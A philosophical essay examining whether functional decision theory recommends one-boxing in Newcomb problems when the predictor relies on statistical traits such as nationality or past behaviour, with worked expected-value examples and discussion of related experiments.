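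Demski concluded that a good account of FDT's counterfactuals would have to handle such cases, and that researchers could begin with strong predictors and extend one-boxing to weaker ones later. This plan is reasonable, but it amounts to conceding that FDT's supporters wanted to take one box in some Newcomb problems and did not yet know how to justify it.

Heighn, a LessWrong contributor who defended FDT in 2021, saw no need for this concession. He argued that the original motivation for FDT was irrelevant and that only whether it gives the right answer matters. He thought it did in both cases. The agent should take one box when the predictor simulates her decision process, and both boxes when it bases its forecast on her nationality, because then her decision procedure has no influence on the forecast.

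Heighn is right that a theory can be true whatever led people to propose it, but the intuition in favour of one-boxing was also evidence for FDT over CDT. If people have that intuition about every accurate predictor, and FDT agrees with it only when the predictor models the agent, then the intuition supports FDT less than it seemed to. Heighn also judges the answers by whether the decision procedure influences the forecast, which is FDT's own standard. A CDT agent would say she has no influence on the forecast in the simulation case either, because the predictor has already finished running the simulation. To persuade her, Heighn would need a reason to prefer FDT's notion of influence to CDT's.

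The payoffs don't provide that reason without further argument. If most Scots take one box and a predictor puts the million in the opaque box for Scots, one-boxers will be richer on average than two-boxers. But a Scot who took both boxes would still get the million, plus another $1,000. Similarly, smokers in the smoking lesion problem die younger on average, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count this against smoking. For them, one-boxers' higher average winnings are a reason to take one box only if those winnings depend on the decision.

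### Why did people want to take one box?

MacAskill claims that the case for one-boxing never rested on the predictor's method. This is partly a historical claim, and the early literature mostly supports it. In his 1969 paper, Nozick describes a being who has often predicted the agent's choices correctly and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong. The being has also often predicted correctly what other people, many of them similar to her, would do in the same situation. Nozick remarks that one could tell a longer story, but he only needs the agent to believe that the prediction is almost certainly right.

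Nozick did suggest a method of prediction in his later restatement for Gardner's column. The being might be a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the state of people's brains before predicting what they will do. Such a student may well be modelling how people decide. But Nozick immediately added that we could imagine the being as God instead, and he didn't say how God would know. He seems to have thought that the method made no difference to the problem.

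Newcomb's own reason for taking only the opaque box was no more specific. According to Benford (2010), who worked with him and often discussed the paradox, Newcomb saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

Lewis came closer than Nozick to making simulation central. He called it the potentially predictive process "par excellence", and for his argument he set aside any other methods, "if such there be". But simulation was not part of his definition of the problem. He required only that the agent can take or leave a thousand, that her choice has no causal effect on whether she gets the million, and that she gets the million if and only if some process yields a result that could justify predicting that she will leave the thousand. Nobody has to make that prediction, since a machine could put the money in the box, or people could do so without thinking of the result as a forecast.

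Lewis also reported that other people took one box because they believed, justifiably in his view, that people who leave the thousand will probably get the million. People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma believe that a like-minded partner will probably cooperate too. Lewis called these beliefs "one opinion in two guises". The likeness between the prisoners matters in this reasoning because it makes one prisoner's choice a good guide to the other's, and any other good guide would work equally well.

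More recent arguments for one-boxing often take the same form. *Two-boxing is irrational* starts with a nearly infallible predictor and immediately considers how confident the agent should be of getting the million if she takes one box. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes the answer people give before they have a theory as "I expect to do better if I one-box". Neither passage mentions a simulation.

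But people who say nothing about a predictor's method may still be assuming one. In *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025), a defender of FDT says the predictor is reliable because she builds an accurate model of the agent. The post compares this to forecasting what a calculator will display for 34 + 42, for which it "seems necessary" to know what function the calculator implements. That is too strong, because someone who saw the calculator display 76 for that sum yesterday can forecast that it will do so again today without knowing that it adds. The post is mainly about another of MacAskill's cases and does not reply to the argument about statistical predictors. Still, modelling would naturally explain how a predictor could almost never be wrong about many different people, and a reader who knows only the predictor's record may well assume something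 like it.

The examples that made one-boxing attractive had much better predictors than MacAskill's argument requires. Nozick's being has never made a known mistake, and Newcomb imagined something like a god. The claim that a predictor who barely beats chance is enough to justify one-boxing comes from calculating expected utility as an EDT agent would. Few people would have found the problem compelling if the predictor had been right 51% of the time. So even if FDT agents take both boxes against most weak predictors, they need not be violating the intuition that led people to one-boxing.

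MacAskill could avoid this difficulty by choosing a crude method that happens to be very accurate, as in Levinstein and Soares's eye-colour example. If accuracy alone justified one-boxing, their blue-eyed agent should take one box even after learning about the method, but they think she should not. A commenter on MacAskill's essay reacted similarly to a predictor who always fills the box for Scots and never for the English. The commenter wrote that an Englishman has no hope of getting the million, so he may as well take the thousand. An EDT agent might agree, the commenter added, because an English one-boxer has no chance of finding the box full. If so, the Englishman might want both boxes because of what he already knows about his chances, and not because he believes one-boxing requires a simulation.

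## Should you one-box when the predictor knows only a trait such as your nationality?

MacAskill gave no figures for his nationality case, so the ones here are invented. A thousand Scots and a thousand English people each face Newcomb's problem once. Of these, 900 Scots and 100 English people take one box, and the rest take both. The predictor knows these tendencies and each person's nationality, but nothing else about them. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for every Scot and leaves the box empty for every English person.

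This predictor is right about the 900 Scots who take one box and the 900 English people who take both, so it is right 90% of the time. The table shows the average winnings, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 (900) | $1,001,000 (100) |
| English | $0 (100) | $1,000 (900) |
| Everyone | $900,000 (1,000) | $101,000 (1,000) |

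Overall, one-boxers are $799,000 better off than two-boxers. But Scots who take both boxes do $1,000 better than Scots who take one, and the same is true of the English.

### Which row should she go by?

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when we divide a population into groups. The reversal happens here because the bottom row is a weighted average of the two rows above it, and 90% of the one-boxers are Scottish but only 10% of the two-boxers are. Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers therefore mostly compares Scots with English people. If a coin toss decided who took one box, about half of each nationality would do so. One-boxers would then average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000, so the reversal would disappear.

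An agent can't tell from the figures alone which row to go by. Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that this depends on what causes what. Suppose a drug seems useless in the whole population but helps both men and women. Since the drug doesn't change anyone's sex, and sex may affect both who takes the drug and who recovers, a doctor should look at men and women separately. But suppose we instead divide the patients by their blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Separating the groups would then hide some of the drug's effect, so the doctor should look at the combined figures.

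Nationality is like sex in this respect, because taking one box doesn't make anyone Scottish. The agent should therefore compare Scots with Scots and English people with English people. In both comparisons, people who take both boxes get more money.

We could also divide people in the standard Newcomb problem by what the predictor foresaw. The payoffs are the same as in the first two rows of the table, and comparing them row by row is the dominance argument for taking both boxes. A CDT agent thinks this division is legitimate because her act has no effect on the prediction. An FDT agent thinks it is a mistake, like dividing patients by blood pressure, because in her graph the prediction is downstream of her function's output. Pearl's rule can't settle their disagreement because it takes the arrows as given. But neither agent draws an arrow from her decision to her nationality, so they agree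 that dividing people by nationality is legitimate in the example of the Scots.

### Rich because they are Scottish

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells uses a very similar case against the argument that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers end up richer. In his Bluecomb problem, an observer has looked at the agent and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if her eyes seemed blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and always takes one box, while Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue nearly always wins $1,000,000 and Green nearly always wins $1,000, but Blue would have had $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, and Green could not have done better. Wells concludes that Blue is irrational but rich. The gap between their winnings is due to the opportunities they had and is not evidence that Blue chose well.

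He contrasts this with a case where winnings do show who chose well. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and players can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000. The coin gives everyone the same chances, so only their choices can explain the difference between these averages.

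By this standard, the $799,000 gap between one-boxers and two-boxers in the nationality case is no evidence for one-boxing. Wells thinks the same is true of the standard Newcomb problem. He imagines a predictor who scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, and says that people with the property simply get better opportunities. A supporter of FDT has to agree with him about eye colour but disagree about at least some brain scans. She can argue that if a scan reveals how someone decides, that person's opportunity depends on their decision, whereas an opportunity based on eye colour couldn't. But this argument assumes that the opportunity depends on the decision, so she can't also use one-boxers' winnings to prove that it does.

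### An agent who knows her nationality

So far the comparison has been between groups of people. An individual agent usually knows which group she belongs to, and this changes what EDT tells her to do. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor fills the box for every Scot, then

P(full | she takes one box, and she is Scottish) = P(full | she takes both, and she is Scottish) = 1.

Once an agent knows her nationality, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. The probability that it contains the money is the same whether she takes one box or two, so an EDT agent takes both. She does so even if she is English and that probability is 0. Wells makes the same point about agents who know their own eye colour. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes in this version of the case, so MacAskill can't use it to show that FDT misses something EDT captures.

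With these stakes, however, the agent has to be almost certain of her nationality. Suppose she was adopted, gives herself a probability *s* of being Scottish, and expects to choose as people of her nationality generally do. Then

p1 = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s))

p2 = 0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9(1 − s)).

If *s* is 0.99, p1 is about 0.999 and p2 about 0.917. The difference is 0.082, far above the 0.001 at which taking one box becomes worthwhile. If *s* is 0.9998, the difference is about 0.0018 and an EDT agent still takes one box. She takes both only when *s* reaches about 0.9999. So an agent who is 99.98% sure that she is Scottish, and almost sure that the box is full, would leave $1,000 behind because taking it would be slight evidence that she is English. Her reasoning is hard to distinguish from that of Nozick's man who gives up an academic career to avoid evidence that he has a fatal gene.

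### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have argued, in what is known as the tickle defence, that a thoughtful agent would not reason like this even if she had no idea where she came from. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the argument with an agent who feels a tickle in her left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed the tickle, or its absence, her choice gives her no further information about the box. If S is the state of the box, A her act and T the tickle, then P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

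Real agents don't feel such a tickle in their fingers. But the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has something that serves the same purpose, which he called a metatickle. This is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that whatever makes her choice predictable can influence it only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one option look best, and that she knows this. When she knows what she believes and wants, she already has all the evidence her choice could provide.

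Suppose a Scottish upbringing leads people to take one box by making them care less about small sums. An agent who doesn't know her nationality notices that she cares little about $1,000 and infers that she is probably Scottish. Taking one box would give her no further evidence of this, so if she still wants the extra $1,000 at all, she takes both boxes.

This works only if nationality affects her choice in no other way. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), one key idea of Eells's defence is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation. If Scots also have habits or impulses that an agent can't detect in herself, her choice will still be some evidence of her nationality. Since a difference of just over 0.001 is enough, even very weak evidence could lead an EDT agent to go back to one-boxing.

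Huttegger also argues that Eells's account of deliberation leaves it unclear whether the metatickle consists of the beliefs the agent starts with or those she ends with. In Newcomb's problem these can differ. As she leans towards one box, she becomes more confident that the box is full, which changes the expected value of each option and may change which way she leans. Brian Skyrms showed that, even if the defence's assumptions hold, this process need not make EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger offers models of deliberation in which it does, but he accepts that the theories can still conflict if the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, had already removed an assumption about how common causes work, so that the defence would rest only on claims about rational deliberation.

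If self-knowledge screens off the correlation between an agent's choice and her nationality, it should also screen off the correlation between her choice and an ordinary Newcomb predictor's forecast, so Eells's agent will take both boxes there too. Someone who prefers EDT to FDT because it recommends one-boxing against any accurate predictor therefore can't use the tickle defence to make EDT recommend two-boxing when the predictor knows only the agent's nationality.

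### An agent who doesn't know

Suppose the agent knows the predictor's rule, thinks she is equally likely to be Scottish or English, and learns nothing useful from introspection. An EDT agent's p1 is 0.9 and her p2 is 0.1. She expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, so she one-boxes.

An FDT agent treats her nationality like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, because her nationality doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. She therefore gives the opaque box a 0.5 probability of being full whichever output she imagines. Taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000, so she takes both.

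MacAskill needs a case like this one, in which the predictor is accurate, the agent's choice is evidence about the forecast, and FDT still recommends two boxes. But the case now resembles the smoking lesion problem so closely that it should prompt similar intuitions. Someone who thinks the agent in that problem may as well smoke will have trouble explaining why a person of unknown nationality should give up $1,000.

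An FDT agent may well take one box if she doesn't know the predictor's rule either. If she thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the predictor ran a perfect simulation of her, and that otherwise it went by nationality, her p1 − p2 is 0.002 and she should take one box. An FDT agent who hears only that a predictor is right 90% of the time will therefore often take one box, even if the predictor in fact goes by nationality. She takes both only if she is nearly certain that the predictor's method is crude, so MacAskill's objection applies to fewer cases than it first appears to.

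### Would the prediction have been different?

In reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter compared how easily an agent can make two predictors wrong, one who knows only her nationality and one who simulated her. If a Scot takes both boxes, the first predictor will still have expected her to take one, while the second will have expected her to take both. Another commenter wrote that when the prediction is based on nationality, "you can freely two-box without changing the predictor's prediction".

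We can strengthen this reply by imagining that all 1,000 Scots took both boxes. If the predictor kept to its rule, each of them would get $1,001,000. The 900 who used to take one box would be $1,000 richer, and nobody would be poorer. Against a perfect simulator, each of those 900 would lose $999,000 by making the same change. So a Scot who takes one box against the nationality predictor can't defend her choice as the best policy for everyone like her, which is often the most appealing argument for one-boxing.

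I find no good answer to this reply as long as the predictor's rule is fixed.

But the rule need not be fixed. MacAskill doesn't say how the predictor learned what Scots do. If it learned by watching them choose, its forecast depends on other people's decisions, which may be related to the agent's own.

### Demski's childhood story

Demski raised this possibility in his comments on MacAskill's draft. Scots presumably choose as they do for some reason. Suppose that 10% of Scots, including the agent, read a particular fairy tale as children, and that the tale partly explains why she takes both boxes. If she imagines her function returning "one box" instead, she should perhaps imagine the other readers taking one box as well. Demski added that this connection is much weaker than the one a simulation would create, and that a change of 10% might not alter the forecast.

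Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses its data. Suppose that, in the invented population, the readers of the tale are the 10% of Scots who take both boxes. If they all switched to one-boxing along with the agent, the Scottish one-boxing rate would rise from 90% to 100%. A predictor who fills the box whenever most Scots take one box would fill it at either rate, so p1 and p2 are both 1, and an FDT agent takes both boxes.

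If the predictor instead fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the Scottish one-boxing rate, p1 is 1 and p2 is 0.9. The difference is 0.1, a hundred times the threshold. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of $901,000. An FDT agent therefore takes one box, although nobody has simulated her and the predictor knows only that she is Scottish.

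The majority rule can also be very sensitive to the choices of a small group. If 45% of Scots always took one box, 45% always took both and the remaining 10% were readers of the tale, the readers would decide the majority. The box would be full if they took one box and empty if they took both, so p1 − p2 would be 1, as it is with a perfect simulator. One of MacAskill's commenters thought that if Scots were known for following FDT, taking one box might be the right choice for a Scot under FDT after all.

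The 90% figure is awkward because an agent who knows that the rate is exactly 90%, and that every reader of the tale chooses as she does, can infer before deciding that she will take both boxes. It is more realistic to suppose that the readers' choices are only loosely connected to hers. Even if only one reader in 50 would have switched with her, the rate would have changed by 0.002, which is enough to justify taking one box when the predictor matches its probability to the rate.

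The fairy tale, like the lesion, is a common cause in the past that no present decision can alter, so a sceptic could object that the two cases are the same. However, the predictor's figures record people's decisions, whereas cancer doesn't depend on what anybody decides. If the tale taught its readers a particular argument for taking both boxes, and each of them went through that argument before choosing, their conclusions would plausibly vary together. If it only made them more impulsive, there is much less reason to think so. Demski's example therefore shows that a predictor's knowing only a person's nationality doesn't rule out subjunctive dependence. To establish the dependence, one would still have to know why Scots choose as they do, and how similar two people's reasoning must be before their choices count as varying together.

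### The green box

In MacAskill's green box example, the predictor expects the paint to tempt the agent into taking both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty. If she knows what the paint means, she can infer from it that the opaque box is empty, and an EDT agent takes both boxes. If she doesn't know, she may still feel drawn to the green box, and that feeling is about the closest thing to a literal tickle in these problems.

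An FDT agent has to ask whether the predictor would have acted differently if her function had returned "one box" when faced with a green box. If the predictor knew only her favourite colour, it would still have painted that box green and left the other one empty, so she takes both. If it also studied how she handles temptation, its forecast might depend on her decision, and she would have a reason to resist taking the green box.

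The example helps MacAskill less if the paint influences the agent too strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent in a Newcomb problem may be unsure whether she can make her act independent of its earlier causes. If she would take the green box whatever she concluded, her conclusion doesn't control her act, and the decision theory she used to reach it makes no practical difference.

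## What if the predictor infers your choice from how you have behaved?

One of MacAskill's predictors in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* knows how the agent has acted before. An FDT agent can't dismiss this predictor as easily as she can dismiss one that relies on her nationality, because her past choices are outputs of her decision function and her being Scottish is not.

The inputs that produced the agent's past behaviour, and how the predictor uses that behaviour, determine whether the forecast depends on her present decision. Suppose three people want to forecast what a calculator will display for 6288 + 1048. The first saw it display 7336 for that sum yesterday and expects the same result. The second watched it answer forty other sums, concluded that it adds, and worked out 7336 herself. The third noticed that it has mostly shown even numbers and guesses that it will show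 another. All three rely on the calculator's past behaviour, but only the first two forecasts depend on what the sum comes to. Yesterday's display was an output of the same function on the same input, and the second person computed the function herself. The third person would have guessed "even" whatever the sum was.

A model fitted to an agent's past choices can therefore represent her decision function or merely correlate with it. A predictor might base its forecast on how she decides, by concluding from her record that she always acts as she would have promised in advance to act, and working out that such a person takes one box. Another predictor might find that people who pay their bills early tend to take one box, and that she pays hers early. This is closer to the nationality case, even though she chose to pay early.

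### Ten forgotten rounds

Suppose an agent has already faced the two boxes ten times with pretend money, and a drug wiped her memory after each trial. She now faces them an eleventh time with real money. She has the same beliefs and goals and hears the same description in every round, so she can't tell a trial from the real round. The predictor counts her choices in the trials, without modeling anyone, and fills the opaque box if she took only that box in at least six of the ten.

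Her decision function has received the same input eleven times. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent imagines her function returning the same output whenever it gets the same input, just as she imagines a sum having the same answer every week. If she imagines it returning "one box" now, she has to imagine that she took one box in all ten trials and that the opaque box is full. If she imagines it returning "both boxes", she has to imagine that she took both in all ten trials and that the opaque box is empty. So p1 is 1, p2 is 0, and she takes one box, as she would against a perfect simulator.

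People are less consistent than this. Suppose that in each trial she had a 1 in 10 chance of slipping and doing the opposite of what her function returned. Then p1 is the chance of at least six successes in ten tries that each succeed with probability 0.9:

p1 = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10 − k), adding up over k from 6 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of ten. This comes to 0.998. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives p2, which is about 0.0001. The majority rule averages out the slips, so the count is a better guide to her function than any single trial.

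MacAskill's step from "neither runs nor represents the algorithm" to "merely statistical" fails here. The predictor has only counted the agent's past choices, yet by FDT's reasoning that count depends on her decision. He could reply that a list of her outputs on this very input represents her decision function. If so, predicting from past conduct does not always count as prediction without representation.

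Even a CDT agent may take one box if there is only one trial and the predictor copies its result. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in the trial or the real round, taking one box now has a half chance of causing the box to be full later. That chance is worth $500,000 to her, while leaving the visible money costs her $500 on average. Some commenters on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reasoned similarly that an agent facing a simulator may herself be the simulation. One of them pointed out that a selfish simulation might not care what happens to the real person. That objection doesn't apply to the agent in the memory case, since she will collect the money herself. But if there are ten trials and the predictor follows the majority, a CDT agent who expects to take both boxes in the other trials will see that taking one box now would not change the prediction.

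### Rounds that only resemble this one

An agent usually knows something of her history, so the input to her decision function is different each time. Suppose she knows she has played ten times before but has forgotten what she chose. In the first round she knew of no earlier rounds, so her function could have returned "one box" then and "both boxes" now without inconsistency, just as 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049 have different answers.

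In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the function's outputs on earlier observations are separate variables from the output the agent is now choosing, so her graph has to specify whether the earlier outputs change when this one does.

We can put a number on this. Let m be the probability that any given earlier choice is linked to the present one, so that she would have made whichever choice she now imagines. If it isn't linked, suppose that either choice was equally likely. In the hypothetical "one box", each earlier round then has a probability of (1 + m)/2 of being a one-box round. In the hypothetical "both boxes", the probability is (1 − m)/2. If the links are independent of one another, the majority rule gives these results:

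| m | p1 | p2 | p1 − p2 | An FDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | One box |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.166 | 0.467 | One box |
| 0.001 | 0.3782 | 0.3757 | 0.0025 | One box |
| 0 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0 | Both boxes |

The difference exceeds the threshold of 0.001 once m is above about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Such a weak link is enough partly because unlinked choices would leave the number of "one box" choices close to half. If each unlinked choice had a 0.9 chance of being "one box", a "one box" majority would be almost certain whatever she imagined, and m would have to be slightly more than 0.01.

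These are still weak requirements, but an agent may have reason to think her choices don't meet them. If she followed the same argument in every round, it is hard to imagine its conclusion changing only in the last one. But if she used to choose on a whim and has only now thought about the problem, her old choices may be unrelated to her present reasoning.

She may also have planned to switch. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that in their preferred version of FDT, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything she might observe. One policy is to take one box for ten rounds and then take both. Against a predictor who only counts her choices in the first ten rounds, this earns $1,000 more in the last round than always taking one box. It would fail against a simulator, because the simulation would include the switch. So an FDT agent has a good reason to take both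 boxes in the last round if she knows that the predictor merely counts and she can treat that round separately.

A CDT agent could carry out nearly the same plan if she knew the rule from the start. Her early acts cause the later forecast, so she would take just one box in six of the ten rounds. If each of those rounds cost her a real $1,000, she would pay $6,000 to secure the million. She would be building a reputation, which every theory can recommend. The theories differ only about what she should do once her choices can no longer affect her reputation.

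The link between the prediction and her decision is weakest when the predictor has records only of habits, such as how often she is late for trains. Being late may correlate with taking both boxes because impatient people do both. Her past decisions about trains are in some sense outputs of her decision function, but the inputs had little in common with two boxes and a predictor. When she imagines taking both boxes, she has no reason to imagine having been late for more trains. An FDT agent should therefore treat such a predictor much like one that relies on nationality. A record of paying at unattended farm stalls would be a harder case, because she might have paid for the same reason that she would leave the visible $1,000.

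### When she remembers her record

Suppose next that she remembers taking one box in nine of the ten rounds and knows the majority rule. She can be sure that the opaque box is full. Given what she remembers, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

This looks like the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. In that problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. If she sees the million, she should take both boxes according to EDT and CDT, but leave the $1,000 according to FDT.

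The difference lies in how each theory uses what she sees. An EDT or CDT agent updates on the sight of the million and compares acts in a world where it is there. An FDT agent uses the observation to pick out which output of her function she is choosing, namely its output on the input "both boxes are full". She doesn't hold the million fixed while she imagines different outputs. If the predictor is 99% accurate, and she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty, her two options are worth

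one box on seeing both full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

both boxes on seeing both full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT and CDT agents will almost always look into an empty box, because a good predictor knows that they would take both boxes if they saw the money. They add that an EDT agent would therefore pay for a blindfold.

The agent who remembers her record also knows that the box is full, but her situation differs from the transparent problem. The transparent predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing exactly what she now sees, whereas the counting predictor looked at ten earlier choices, all made before she had ten rounds to remember. FDT's verdict in the transparent problem therefore doesn't automatically apply here. If she is sure that her earlier choices would have been the same whatever she does now, then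 on FDT, as on EDT and CDT, she should take both boxes.

If she thinks there is a real chance that her past behavior would have been different had her decision been different, FDT may tell her to leave the $1,000. She would then give weight to a hypothetical in which her record differs from the one she clearly remembers. MacAskill thinks such advice is fatal to the theory. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most.

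MacAskill's main example is Bomb. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has simulated the agent choosing between two boxes. It leaves a note saying that it expected her to take the right-hand box and has therefore put a bomb in the left-hand one. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the left-hand box despite the bomb. Demski defended this choice in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, saying that we should judge it by the odds before she read the note. On those odds, an agent who would take the left-hand box will almost certainly not find a bomb there and will save $100. Demski compared an agent who does find one to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost.

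That defence doesn't help much with the counting predictor. Someone who takes one box ten times and both boxes the eleventh has changed her mind, which is far more common than a trillion-trillion-to-one accident. The prior odds favour leaving the $1,000 only if her choices are linked across rounds. Another commenter asked what the simulation in Bomb sees. If it sees no bomb, its input differs from hers, and the commenter thought a theory closely related to FDT would then let her take the right-hand box.

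### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares don't always require the predictor to do anything like simulation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

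Once she is safely in the city, EDT and CDT tell her to keep her money. If she knows in the desert that she will do this, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost certainly leaves her there. An FDT agent pays when she arrives. Suppose the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises and false ones. Then being someone who pays is worth

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990,

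and being someone who doesn't is worth

0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to the transparent Newcomb problem. They don't mention the driver running a model of anyone. If the agent should pay according to FDT, then FDT must allow the driver's decision to depend on hers even when the driver doesn't simulate her.

But the driver only has to detect whether the agent believes her own promise. The agent herself predicts what she will do in the city by thinking about how she would choose there, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agents are clever enough to know this about themselves. So the agent does represent her own decision function, and the driver detects the result, perhaps from her face or voice. If she sincerely expected to pay and then found a reason not to, even a driver who could detect every lie would have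 let her into the car.

The hitchhiker case is therefore good evidence that FDT doesn't require the predictor to represent the agent. It doesn't support the claim that a prediction based on a trait like nationality depends on her decision, because such a trait carries no information about what she has concluded. The case also challenges Guaranteed Payoffs, as several commenters on MacAskill's essay noticed. In the city the agent is certain of her situation and loses $1,000 by paying, yet many people think she should pay. Under his global CDT, MacAskill can say that she should become the sort of person who pays, but that paying is still the wrong act.

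### A shrewd judge of character

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is a perceptive person who talks to the agent for an hour and then relies on instinct. The hitchhiker case suggests that an FDT agent should take one box, but there is also a case for taking both. She would like to convey that she will take one box only if the predictor can tell that she will, which is subtle enough that people rarely manage it unless they know each other well. If the predictor responds only to a general air of honesty, her decision makes little difference to the prediction, so she might as well take both boxes, as the predictor will probably have expected.

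With Newcomb's stakes, her decision makes "little difference" only if it changes the chance of a favourable forecast by less than 0.001. If deciding to take one box raised that chance from 0.50 to 0.51, she should take one. Paying the driver is worthwhile as long as the driver is right more than 50.025% of the time about both honest and dishonest passengers. An FDT agent who pays a driver who is a mediocre lie detector therefore can't justify taking both boxes merely because a human judge is unreliable. She needs to believe that the judge's impression would be the same whatever she decided.

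The case for taking both boxes is much stronger at everyday stakes, because few people can predict a stranger's choice accurately enough to make one-boxing the better bet. If the opaque box could hold no more than $2,000, a judge who was equally accurate about both choices would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff, even if every correct forecast depended on the agent's decision.

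### Predicting rock, paper, scissors

Some simple programs play rock-paper-scissors by looking at a player's last few moves, finding what she usually did after the same sequence, and choosing the move that beats it. They keep a tally of her past moves but have no model of her reasoning. Suppose such a program predicts her move correctly half the time and, when it is wrong, she is equally likely to have played either of the other two moves. She loses half her games, wins a quarter and draws a quarter. At $1 a game, she loses an average of 25 cents per game.

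A CDT agent has trouble responding to this. Whatever fixed probabilities she gives to the program's next move, the expected values of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or higher. She would therefore never pay ten cents to sit out the game. An FDT agent who expects the program to be right half the time, whichever move her function returns, values every move at −25 cents and would pay the ten cents. She could do better still by rolling a die to choose her moves, since no tally would then help the program predict them.

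Her expectation is reasonable only if she can't tell what the program is about to do. Suppose she knows its method and remembers that she has usually played paper after two rocks. She has just played two rocks, so the program will expect paper and play scissors. She plays rock and wins. In the same way, an agent can build a record of taking one box and then take both. She couldn't beat a simulator this way, because its simulation of her would play rock too.

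### What people do when they think a program has predicted them

MacAskill says that the case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested people's reactions to something close to a statistical predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 40 subjects read about a fictitious computer program that predicted their choices from an existing database. Twenty-six of them (65%) took one box, and the other 14 took both.

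Shafir and Tversky had a computer program make the forecast to discourage the thought that a choice could change it retroactively. They held that without backward causation there is no reason to take one box. They therefore attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the forecast even though they don't believe it can. An EDT agent would object that the forecast's accuracy is reason enough to take one box.

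The result is some evidence for MacAskill, because most subjects were willing to take one box without hearing about a simulation. But showing that the predictor's method made no difference to them would require describing a simulator to a similar group and comparing the answers. Some subjects may also have believed in backward causation. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies, with a one-boxing majority in the first and a two-boxing majority in the second. It attributes the change to the second study's better control over beliefs about backward causation.

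Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran a much larger set of experiments that included a comparison with chance. They offered 1,002 people a sure $1 and an opaque box that held either $3 or nothing. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only the opaque box when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided the contents. In the second, 45% and 42% of the two AI groups took only the box, compared with 15.3% of those who faced a random process. Some people evidently leave the sure money for reasons unrelated to prediction, so we shouldn't attribute all of Shafir and Tversky's 65% to the program.

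Naito and Shirado didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. In the second study, participants in the two AI groups guessed on average that it would match their choice about 62% of the time. With these stakes, taking one box has the higher expected value only if p1 − p2 is more than one third, so a predictor that is equally accurate about both choices has to be right more than two thirds of the time. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so an EDT agent with the average belief would have taken both. Guesses varied, but one-boxers' guesses did not differ significantly from two-boxers'. One-boxers don't seem to have based their choice on a calculation from the predictor's accuracy.

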